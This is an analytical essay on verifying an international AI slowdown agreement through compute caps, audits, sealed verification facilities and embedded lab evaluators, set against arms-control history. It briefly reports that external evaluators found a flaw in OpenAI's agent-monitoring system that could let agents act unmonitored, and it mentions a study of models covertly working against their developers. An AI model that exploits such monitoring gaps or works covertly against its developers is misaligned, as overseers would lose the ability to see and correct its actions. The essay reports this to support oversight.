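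Auditors could also check the lab's records by repeating some of the work. The lab would log every job and save copies of its models at intervals during training. An auditor would pick a random stretch of training, rerun it from the saved copy and compare the results. If 1% of the logged work is false, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of including some of it and 300 have a 95% chance. The results may differ slightly even when the lab is honest, because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result for the same calculation, so auditors would have to decide how much difference to tolerate. They would also need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the lab's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

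Auditors could then add up the verified work to find how much computing is left over. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If auditors verify 97% of them, 216,000 remain. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, so the unverified hours are too few to hide one in a month but enough over four months. Power meters and other sensors could provide an independent estimate of the total. But it is hard to infer the type of work from power use alone, particularly if the lab wants to mislead. Scher and Thiergart think this would be easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code, since they could then learn how each kind of job affects the meter readings.

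When a lab rents its chips, the cloud provider can do some of the checking. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) argues that providers could probably notice when customers split or alter their jobs to avoid a rule. That helps only if the provider wants to find out, and a provider under orders from a cheating government would not report anything.

### How soon the methods could be ready

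Baker and colleagues arrange the main methods in six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and the others would serve as backup. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but a government could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews by keeping a project small and its staff frightened. The technical layers are valuable because they do not depend on staff being willing to speak, but none of them is finished.

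| Method | Usable now? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts, cameras | Yes | Permission to enter |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Yes | Evidence of how well they work against a state |
| National intelligence | Yes | A way for others to check the findings |
| Limits on connections between chips | Nearly | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Network taps | No | About a year's work, on a rough estimate |
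| FlexHEG devices | No | Under two years to design and test one version, then fitting it to chips |
| Robust security features in chips | Only weaker versions | About two years' work, on a rough estimate; replacement of some older chips |
| Re-running logged work | No | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Power meters and other sensors | No | Better predictions of the power each job should use |

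The estimates for taps and chip security are guesses from the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* The post suggests that governments could begin with crude measures, any one of which would probably make training infeasible with today's algorithms. Developing algorithms to get around them might take at least a year, by which time better chip security could be close. But this assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for new algorithms. If it does, the crude measures could fail before their replacements are ready. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology. They think the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research, but that governments could still verify many agreements very soon if necessary, mainly by giving inspectors more access.

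An agreement signed in 2027 would depend mostly on people: inspectors who count chips, spies, and employees who talk. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and the devices until both have improved substantially.

### Auditing a lab's computing logs

A cap on the share of computing requires an account of everything a lab does with its chips. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step procedure.

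1. **Logging.** The company records every job in a database, with the GPU-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. (A GPU is the usual kind of AI chip.) A research job also lists its code and data, and inference lists the model and the number of tokens. Jobs carry pointers to one another, so that an auditor who finds an experiment started by an AI agent can trace the agent and any further jobs that it launched.
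2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much computing stood idle, because of breakdowns, for example, or because new racks had not started work.
3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, its methods, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes some of the projects that it counted as non-capabilities work, perhaps 30, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used.
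4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

The random sample in the third step takes little effort and is fairly good at catching mislabelled projects. If 10% of the computing labelled as non-capabilities work is mislabelled, the chance that at least one such project turns up among the 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is about 45%. But the reader still has to recognise the project from a description written by the company.

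Some records will be incomplete because the company has agreed not to keep the text of certain customers' conversations, so an auditor could see how many tokens those customers used but not what for. Converting between chips also requires judgement, because a new chip may be twice as fast as an old one at one task and four times as fast at another. Idle computing comes to 7% in Dean and Larsen's example. An auditor has to make sure that those chips really were idle, and power meters would be well suited to that.

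Dean and Larsen want companies to make their disclosures where false statements carry a penalty, first under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and later in financial filings. Executives and directors would then want to check the figures themselves before signing them. Executives might still lie, and employees might deceive their own leadership. A company could also reduce its reported share without anyone lying outright, for example by outsourcing work. A legal penalty also deters much less if the government that would impose it takes part in the deception.

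Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They claim that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but no outsider has yet tested this on a real lab. If the figure means six percentage points of a lab's total computing, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%. That would be almost a third more than the rule allowed, but far less than the 66% in the example without a limit, so the audit would still show that the company had slowed down.

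An audit with the same error would be useless for enforcing a low compute cap. For a lab with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in under 12 hours. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by having inspectors approve individual runs.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

The methods above are mostly still proposals, but embedded evaluators have been at work since the summer. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, before the companies made their commitments in September. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They examined the internal system that monitors OpenAI's agents and found several new weaknesses, including one that could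 have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, and they had not verified the company's claim that it had fixed the problems in its production safeguards.

Anthropic has since gone further by giving six METR employees offices and laptops at the company and access to roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, although Anthropic can make limited redactions. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the top of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest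 level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Even METR's team has no automatic access to the architecture of Anthropic's models, because evaluators may also work for other companies and Anthropic fears leaks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The team is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. The lack of access to the architecture would be a problem for a treaty inspector, since a better architecture can get more capability out of a permitted training run.

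The most relevant test so far is METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, because a slowdown would limit that pace. Anthropic says the study is separate from its embedded evaluator programme, but the access was similar. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, with some 15 interviews. METR saw data on training and computing, as well as the scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the near doubling in pace it found had really been a factor of 1.3 or 3, but was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause.

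METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a wide range for the acceleration, even though its team worked inside the lab with Anthropic's cooperation. The evaluators report that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. If a treaty limited the rate of improvement itself, even inspectors with full access could have trouble telling a compliant lab from one improving at twice the permitted rate.

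Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason to withhold the details, and it would be a stronger one if the reader were a rival government.

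Still, the access produced some unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme, which it announced on November 16, is narrower. Four organisations have agreed tasks:

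- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, with a team of six for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will review the tests of alignment that OpenAI carries out after training.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

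Apollo's assessors receive material including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), their access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI; the company can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

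Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four evaluating organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A treaty inspector would have to make the equivalent check of whether a lab follows the treaty.

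### Whether a rival could trust them

A foreign government would want to know who chose the evaluators and who pays them. Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, the consulting company it named in September as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 researchers signed a letter that month asking for evaluators without other significant business with the labs. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept METR's independence if some American officials doubt it.

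Chinese officials would have other reasons for doubt. METR is an American organisation, so Washington could probably stop it from revealing a secret government project. Evaluators at one company also cannot rule out that another lab is doing what the first has stopped. The same objections would apply, probably more strongly, to a Chinese evaluator reporting on a Chinese lab.

A rival would also have reason to believe an evaluator who criticises the host, because the host would have preferred silence, and to discount one who reports that all is well. Evaluators chosen by the labs could therefore raise a rival's suspicions more easily than calm them. They would be useful for domestic law and as one source among several, but a treaty would need inspectors whom the rival government had appointed or at least accepted. AI companies already worry that evaluators could leak secrets to competitors,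 and they would worry far more about an inspector sent by Beijing.

### Which limits inspectors could check

Inspectors could check a compute cap well at large declared sites, even with today's methods, if governments gave them enough access. They could count the chips, restrict the connections between them and examine the biggest runs. A high cap is easier to check than a low one, because a run that breaks it needs more chips and time, which makes it harder to hide. Rented chips are only a little harder to check if the cloud provider cooperates.

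Outsiders could partly check a cap on the share of computing that a lab spends on capabilities work. An audit can show a large shift from capabilities work to serving customers, but it cannot settle a dispute over a few percentage points. Required waiting periods before a lab uses a new model in its research could also be partly checked. Dean and Larsen think that similar disclosures could help verify these, and logs of internal inference would show which model had helped with which research job. Inspectors would still have to trust that the log was complete and agree on when each model was finished.

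Inspectors can easily check whether a model the lab hands over stays within a capability limit, apart from the disagreements between testers described earlier. It is much harder to check that the lab has handed over its most capable model. Chip attestation might eventually link each tested model to the training run that produced it, but only for training on chips that inspectors already know about.

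Bans on research are the hardest to enforce inside a lab. A researcher can think of a better training method without using any chips, and a first test may need very few. Inspectors might learn of the method from an interview, a whistleblower or the code of a later large run, but by then other people could know it. Small hidden sites are about as hard to police. A site with a few hundred chips does not stand out by its size or power use, and better algorithms make it more useful every year. To detect either, governments would have to rely mainly on informants and intelligence, whose evidence is the hardest to show to anyone else.

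## Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Inspectors would learn the most if a lab let them go anywhere and read anything, but no government will give a rival that much access. How much access a government can safely give depends on what it would expose.

### The secrets at stake

Model weights are the secret that most deserves protection, because a rival that copied them would gain the abilities the agreement was meant to delay. Inspectors can usually test a model without copying its weights. Counting chips doesn't expose the weights either, so a lab that cites them as a reason to refuse a count probably has another reason.

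Training methods are harder to inspect without giving away secrets. An inspector who memorised a better algorithm could speed up development at home, which would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But if the agreement bans certain research, inspectors have to examine the methods. A lab would call its method a trade secret whether the method was banned or legal, so inspectors couldn't judge compliance from that claim alone.

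Inspectors rarely need to know what a customer, such as a hospital, asked a chatbot, and customers never agreed to an inspection. But a lab could hide its own research by recording it as a confidential customer's work.

Military and intelligence work offers the best cover for a secret training run. The questions that an army puts to a model could reveal its plans, so nobody could dismiss a state's objection to inspections as a pretext, even though the state could be hiding a training run in the same buildings.

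A country's total computing capacity is sensitive too. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an August article for War on the Rocks, that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. A list of data centres would also show an attacker what to target. But inspectors cannot enforce a limit on computing without knowing roughly how many chips a country has, so governments would have to disclose at least a rough count.

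### How much openness an agreement can bear

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to find a limit that leaves both better off. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they so seldom do. In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. The argument has five steps:

1. An agreement saves both states the cost of arming and of responding to it. The monitoring state can use part of the saving to reward the other for complying.
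2. The other state will still cheat if it has a good enough chance of succeeding before anyone notices. The chance of detection therefore has to be high enough to deter it.
3. Spies and satellites sometimes provide that chance. If they do not, the state can admit inspectors, and with enough access they would be certain to detect cheating.
4. The same access can reveal weaknesses that would help the monitoring state in a war or a new arms race. If that state would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement, the inspected state is not safe.
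5. An agreement that needs inspections is therefore possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating and still leaves the inspected state safe.

The model gives a formula for the minimum chance of detection. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the cheat succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement is worth to the two states together, compared with its collapse. G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%, the inspectors need a one in three chance of detecting the attempt. If faster research doubles λ to 20%, they need an 87.5% chance.

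The monitoring an agreement needs also depends on how much a violator could gain. Coe and Vaynman note that it takes less monitoring to hold a skilled nuclear state to a hundred weapons than to zero, because a few extra weapons change the balance less at the higher limit. By the same reasoning, a slowdown that leaves both sides with strong lawful models could tolerate more missed violations than a halt. That would not hold if recursive self-improvement turned a small illegal lead into a large one.

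In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict. This is probably too optimistic for AI, because the model's inspectors sometimes miss a violation but never report a false one. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a higher rate would make an agreement harder to sustain.

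States may resist inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks had run down. If China had fewer chips than its rivals believed, its government might refuse a count for the same reason. The naval treaties of the period avoided this problem because spies could see battleships under construction, so no country had to let inspectors in.

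The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspections because the missiles it covered were mobile and satellites could lose track of them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. The final treaty limited the monitoring of missile production to one facility on each side, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Looking at the missiles from outside might not have been enough, because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

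The Soviet position changed too, as the leadership came to believe that the armed forces were mostly protecting their own inefficiency. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book finds more generally that uncertainty caused by political change at home can make arms control possible. So political change, as well as better equipment, can increase the amount of access a state will tolerate.

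### Between missile silos and biotechnology

Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies by two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and therefore how much else an inspector might see. Missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from ordinary industry. Biotechnology is the opposite. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Nuclear fuel plants are hard to tell from the start of a weapons programme but isolated from most other military activity, which helps explain why governments accept intrusive inspections of them.

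AI computing falls between silos and biotechnology. Large clusters are easy to see, so counting chips is more like counting silos. Working out what the chips are doing is more like inspecting a fermenter, because the same chips can serve customers, train a model or analyse intelligence. This is another reason to prefer limits on large training runs to a cap on the share of computing, which would require inspectors to classify everything. Governments could also make AI computing less integrated by moving military work into separate buildings, but idle military chips could then no longer serve customers.

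Better technology may not ease the conflict between detection and secrecy. Daley argues that the AI systems that help inspectors find a forbidden run can also infer other things from the same data. A series of routine compliance reports could reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and a record of broken chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Governments also have to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from data stored today. If a government responds by providing less data, its rival becomes less certain of compliance and demands more access, which makes the government more worried about spying.

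This is a serious objection to handing over detailed records, but it is weaker if inspectors receive very little information. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so one answer a fortnight gives them at most 26 bits a year. No analyst, human or AI, could reconstruct a training method from those bits alone. Daley's own remedy, filterability, is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what inspectors collect, keep and disclose. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but regards success against a hostile state as conjecture.

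### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 protects chemical companies' trade secrets through managed access, which lets the host country negotiate what inspectors see when they investigate a suspected breach. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals listed in the treaty, and it can ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

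Much of this would work in a data centre. Staff could cover the cabling, turn off the screens and let inspectors choose 5 of 20 halls to enter. If 4 of the halls held undeclared chips, the inspectors would have a 72% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one did, the chance would be 25%.

Managed access is less useful for finding out what the chips have computed. A forbidden chemical may leave residue on the equipment, but a chip normally keeps no trace of what it computed last month. The evidence is in the lab's records, which inspectors cannot read if the host has logged off the computers that hold them.

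### Devices that answer only yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when a country agrees to dismantle warheads. They need to know that each object is a real warhead, but the host must not let them learn how it works. One solution is an electronic information barrier. A detector inside a closed container measures the object's radiation, and a processor checks the result against agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A green or red light then shows whether the object passed, and nobody sees the measurements.

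The inspectors may suspect the host of rigging the light, while the host may suspect that the device contains a hidden memory or transmitter. To reassure both, the two sides can build several identical devices. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others apart to look for tampering. The host keeps the device used for the measurement.

The criteria can be sensitive too, because they have to describe real warheads. Inspectors can instead compare the object with a template, a warhead they already believe to be genuine. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment on a way to make this comparison without measuring the secret information. The method is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

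*ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses film. The host exposes two films in advance with the negative image of the warhead and seals them in boxes. The inspectors decide which film goes with the template and which with the object under test. Radiation passing through each object adds the positive image, so if everything matches, both films come out an even grey. A host with a fake could prepare one film to match it but would have to guess where the inspectors would put that film. The host would escape detection half the time in one test and about once in 1,000 times over ten. The method still depends on a genuine template, as do all comparisons of this kind, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017).

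A genuine template is easier to find in AI. A lab can register a model's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The lab can therefore commit to a version of the model by handing over its hash, without showing the model itself. Warhead researchers have borrowed this idea for tracking weapons. The prototype in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither side has to rely entirely on the other's cryptography.

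Trustworthy hardware is harder to provide for AI. A radiation detector can use a processor simple enough for both sides to examine, but a frontier model needs powerful chips. Baker and colleagues describe checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem. Existing chips have protected modes, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these are better suited to checking a single chip than to certifying a whole frontier training run.

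### From a log entry to an answer

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and a separate sealed facility would later check some of the data behind them. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but the paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in only a few months.

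Suppose a treaty requires labs to wait 60 days after registering a model before using it in research. On 3 March a researcher asks a model to improve some code. The lab records that it used model M, which it registered on 20 December. Inspectors want to know whether M wrote the answer or the lab used a newer, forbidden model.

1. **Registration.** In December the lab gave the inspectors a hash of M's weights.
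2. **Capture.** The researcher's request passes through the gateway on its way into the data centre, and the answer passes through on its way out. The gateway hashes both and sends the hashes to the inspectors, who note the time. The lab keeps the text.
3. **Logging.** The lab records the model and all the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
4. **Challenge.** In April the inspectors pick the answer's hash at random. The lab could not have known in March that they would choose it.
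5. **Delivery.** The lab sends the request, the answer, the log entry and M's weights to the sealed facility. A computer there hashes the files again to confirm that they are the ones from December and March.
6. **Re-running.** The computer gives M the same request under the same settings and compares the new answer with the old one.
7. **Result.** If the answers match and M was at least 60 days old, the inspectors receive a "yes". Otherwise they receive a "no". The facility then erases the files.

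If a lab misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, no matter how many records there are. Cankaya and colleagues calculate this as 1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200. The sealed facility would need only 10 chips running all the time to repeat 0.1% of the work of a 10,000-chip site, though a large model might need more at once.

An honest lab could also fail, because chips do not always reproduce a calculation exactly. If one honest record in 1,000 failed to reproduce, the same formula gives the lab a 96% chance of at least one failure in 3,200 challenges. The facility could allow for this by answering "yes" if there were no more than ten failures. Only about one honest lab in 2,000 would then get a "no", but a lab that also falsified 0.1% of its records would pass about 94% of the time. A lab that falsified 1% would almost certainly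 fail. A single answer for the whole batch also reveals less than a separate answer for each challenge, but inspectors would not learn from a "no" which records had failed or why.

### What still leaks, and whom each side must trust

The inspectors would see when each hash arrived, so over a year they could learn when the data centre was busy, when it broke down and perhaps when the lab launched a product. The gateway could hide most of this pattern by sending one combined hash an hour, but the inspectors would then know less precisely when each record was made. The number of chips in the sealed facility would also give them a rough idea of the size of the lab's models.

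Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway so that neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, let the lab see everything sent to the inspectors and check that it is only a hash. Other parts of the gateway remove places where the lab could hide messages in its outgoing traffic. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needs, so that neither can control the result.

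Both sides then have to place much of their trust in the sealed facility, which the design does not cover. The lab has to believe that nobody there will copy its weights, and the inspectors have to believe that the "yes" is genuine. Scher and Thiergart think such facilities need to be developed early. The two governments could jointly guard one on the host's territory and take apart randomly chosen machines, as they would with an information barrier. But Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip security that concludes no single inspection technique is enough against a highly capable adversary.

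The inspectors also need to know that every cable passes through the gateway and that nobody carries data out by hand. Even then, the gateway would only make it difficult to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the data centre unnoticed, not prevent the run itself. A government could train a model there in secret, expel the inspectors and then remove the model.

The sealed facility can only run checks precise enough to program. It could verify the age of a model or the number of operations in a run, but not whether a new method "significantly" improves general capabilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that legal and political obstacles may also arise before engineering ones do. For example, a lab may have promised customers that no outsider will process their data, and a court might not accept an international inspection as an exception.

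### When a state refuses

Some states will still refuse, and the other side will have to decide how to interpret the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

Iraq shows how badly this presumption can fail. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had concealed the programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, that office also protected Saddam while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman claim that without this conflict between inspection and security, Iraq could have proved its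 compliance and avoided the 2003 war. That is difficult to know, but there is good evidence that officials misread the refusals.

Refusing an inspection is stronger evidence of cheating when the inspection would have protected the state's legitimate secrets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of suspected states are cheating and that 90% of those would refuse an inspection. If inspectors demand unlimited access and 60% of honest states also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating only from 10% to about 14%. If inspectors instead offer a sealed test that protects legitimate secrets, and only 5% of honest states refuse, a refusal raises it to about 67%. A rival therefore has much better grounds for suspicion when a state rejects several safe ways to show whether it is complying.

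Even 67% leaves a one in three chance that the state is honest. Treating the refusal first as a procedural breach, an option Baker and colleagues also mention, would be safer. The treaty could then require the state to offer another form of evidence without anyone having to accuse it of a secret training run.

Some military sites will probably stay closed whatever the inspectors offer. A treaty could let each side keep a fixed number of chips at such sites, with inspectors counting the chips on the way in and metering the power from outside. On the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 uninspected H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so this exemption would make a cap as low as MIRI's unenforceable. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need about eight years to exceed the limit. An army that relies on AI will probably want far more than 1,000 uninspected chips, and the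 cap would have to be higher to allow for them.

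## What makes a breach ambiguous

When a military site is closed, rival governments can't be sure what happened inside. But even governments with the same evidence can disagree about whether there was a breach, because they may doubt any of five separate things.

The parties may doubt whether the event happened. More evidence can settle this, such as a site visit, a sample or a reading from another sensor. If they agree on the event but disagree about whether the rule forbade it, more evidence helps little, and they have to agree on what the rule means. If they cannot tell who was responsible, they need attribution, which means tracing the act to a person or organisation and deciding whether a state must answer for it. If they doubt the accused's intent, the accused should explain what it did, preferably with records that existed before the accusation. If they disagree about whether the breach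 mattered, somebody has to assess what the violator gained and what others lost.

The wrong remedy can make a dispute worse. A government that demands inspections to settle an argument about the agreement's wording will look as if it wants to spy. An apology for an accident will not calm a rival that thinks the whole project was illegal.

Doubt about what happened can also keep an activity out of an agreement altogether. Daley, in War on the Rocks, recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. For AI, Daley distinguishes a hidden cluster of chips, which is a problem of detection, from a training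 run spread across several companies or countries, which is a problem of accounting and attribution.

### Disputed facts: Sverdlovsk and yellow rain

In the spring of 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The city had a military microbiology site. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned developing and stockpiling germs as weapons since 1975. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from an illegal programme, and raised the matter in March 1980. The Soviet government admitted the outbreak but blamed contaminated meat.

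The story could have been true, because anthrax infects livestock and people can catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who studied the case, at one time thought it plausible. The American evidence came mainly from intelligence and émigrés' reports, which outsiders could not check. The dispute lasted until May 1992, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team then went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and livestock had died further along the same line. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

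Sverdlovsk also shows why explaining an accident may not be enough. Nobody meant to release the spores, but the weapons programme that produced them was deliberate. The convention allows work with dangerous germs for protective purposes, such as making vaccines, so if Moscow had admitted the leak in 1980, the argument would have moved from what had happened to what the anthrax was for. The convention survived the affair but still has no inspectorate.

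By contrast, the evidence for the "yellow rain" accusations grew weaker over time. In the late 1970s Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill. In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with poisons made by fungi. His physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The following year the American government extended the charge to Afghanistan and estimated that the alleged attacks had killed more than 10,000 people there and in Laos and Cambodia.

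Moscow denied the charge, and experts appointed by the United Nations could neither prove nor dismiss it. Other laboratories, including Britain's, did not find the poisons in the samples they tested. Meselson and several colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of digested pollen, and proposed that they were wild honeybee droppings. In 1984 the researchers were caught in a shower of such droppings in Thailand. An American government team working in the region also failed to confirm the attacks, but Washington never formally withdrew the accusation. The agreements in question, the convention and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, both survived.

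Even proof of an attack would have left the Soviet role in doubt. Laotian and Vietnamese forces had allegedly carried out the attacks in Southeast Asia with poison supplied by the Soviet Union. A leaf sample might identify the poison, but not who made it or who ordered its use. Haig had publicly accused Moscow before anyone had established which poison, if any, had been used, and governments find it hard to retreat from a charge of mass killing.

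### A disputed rule: the Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar, a huge structure in central Siberia. Nobody doubted that it existed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inside could help guide a national missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia.

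The Soviet government said that the radar would track satellites, and the treaty allowed satellite-tracking radars anywhere. Photographs could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but its legality depended on its function, and it had not yet been switched on. The Reagan administration called it "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and a definite one a year later. In September 1987 the Soviets let a group of American congressmen inspect the unfinished radar. The visitors judged that it was not yet a violation, so the visit did not settle when the breach would begin.

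In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

The radar turned out to be a real breach, but its purpose was less alarming than Washington had feared. Soviet officials seem to have put it inland mostly because building in the far north was harder and more expensive. The United States could safely argue for six years because one unfinished radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A frontier lab can do much more in six years. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the estimate used earlier for compute caps, a training run at the end of the dispute would produce as much capability as one 729 times larger at the start.

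### A disputed purpose: the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover sea-launched or air-launched missiles, and it let countries test those on land from fixed launchers built only for testing. According to American intelligence, Russia exploited this exception by first testing the 9M729 cruise missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then testing the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

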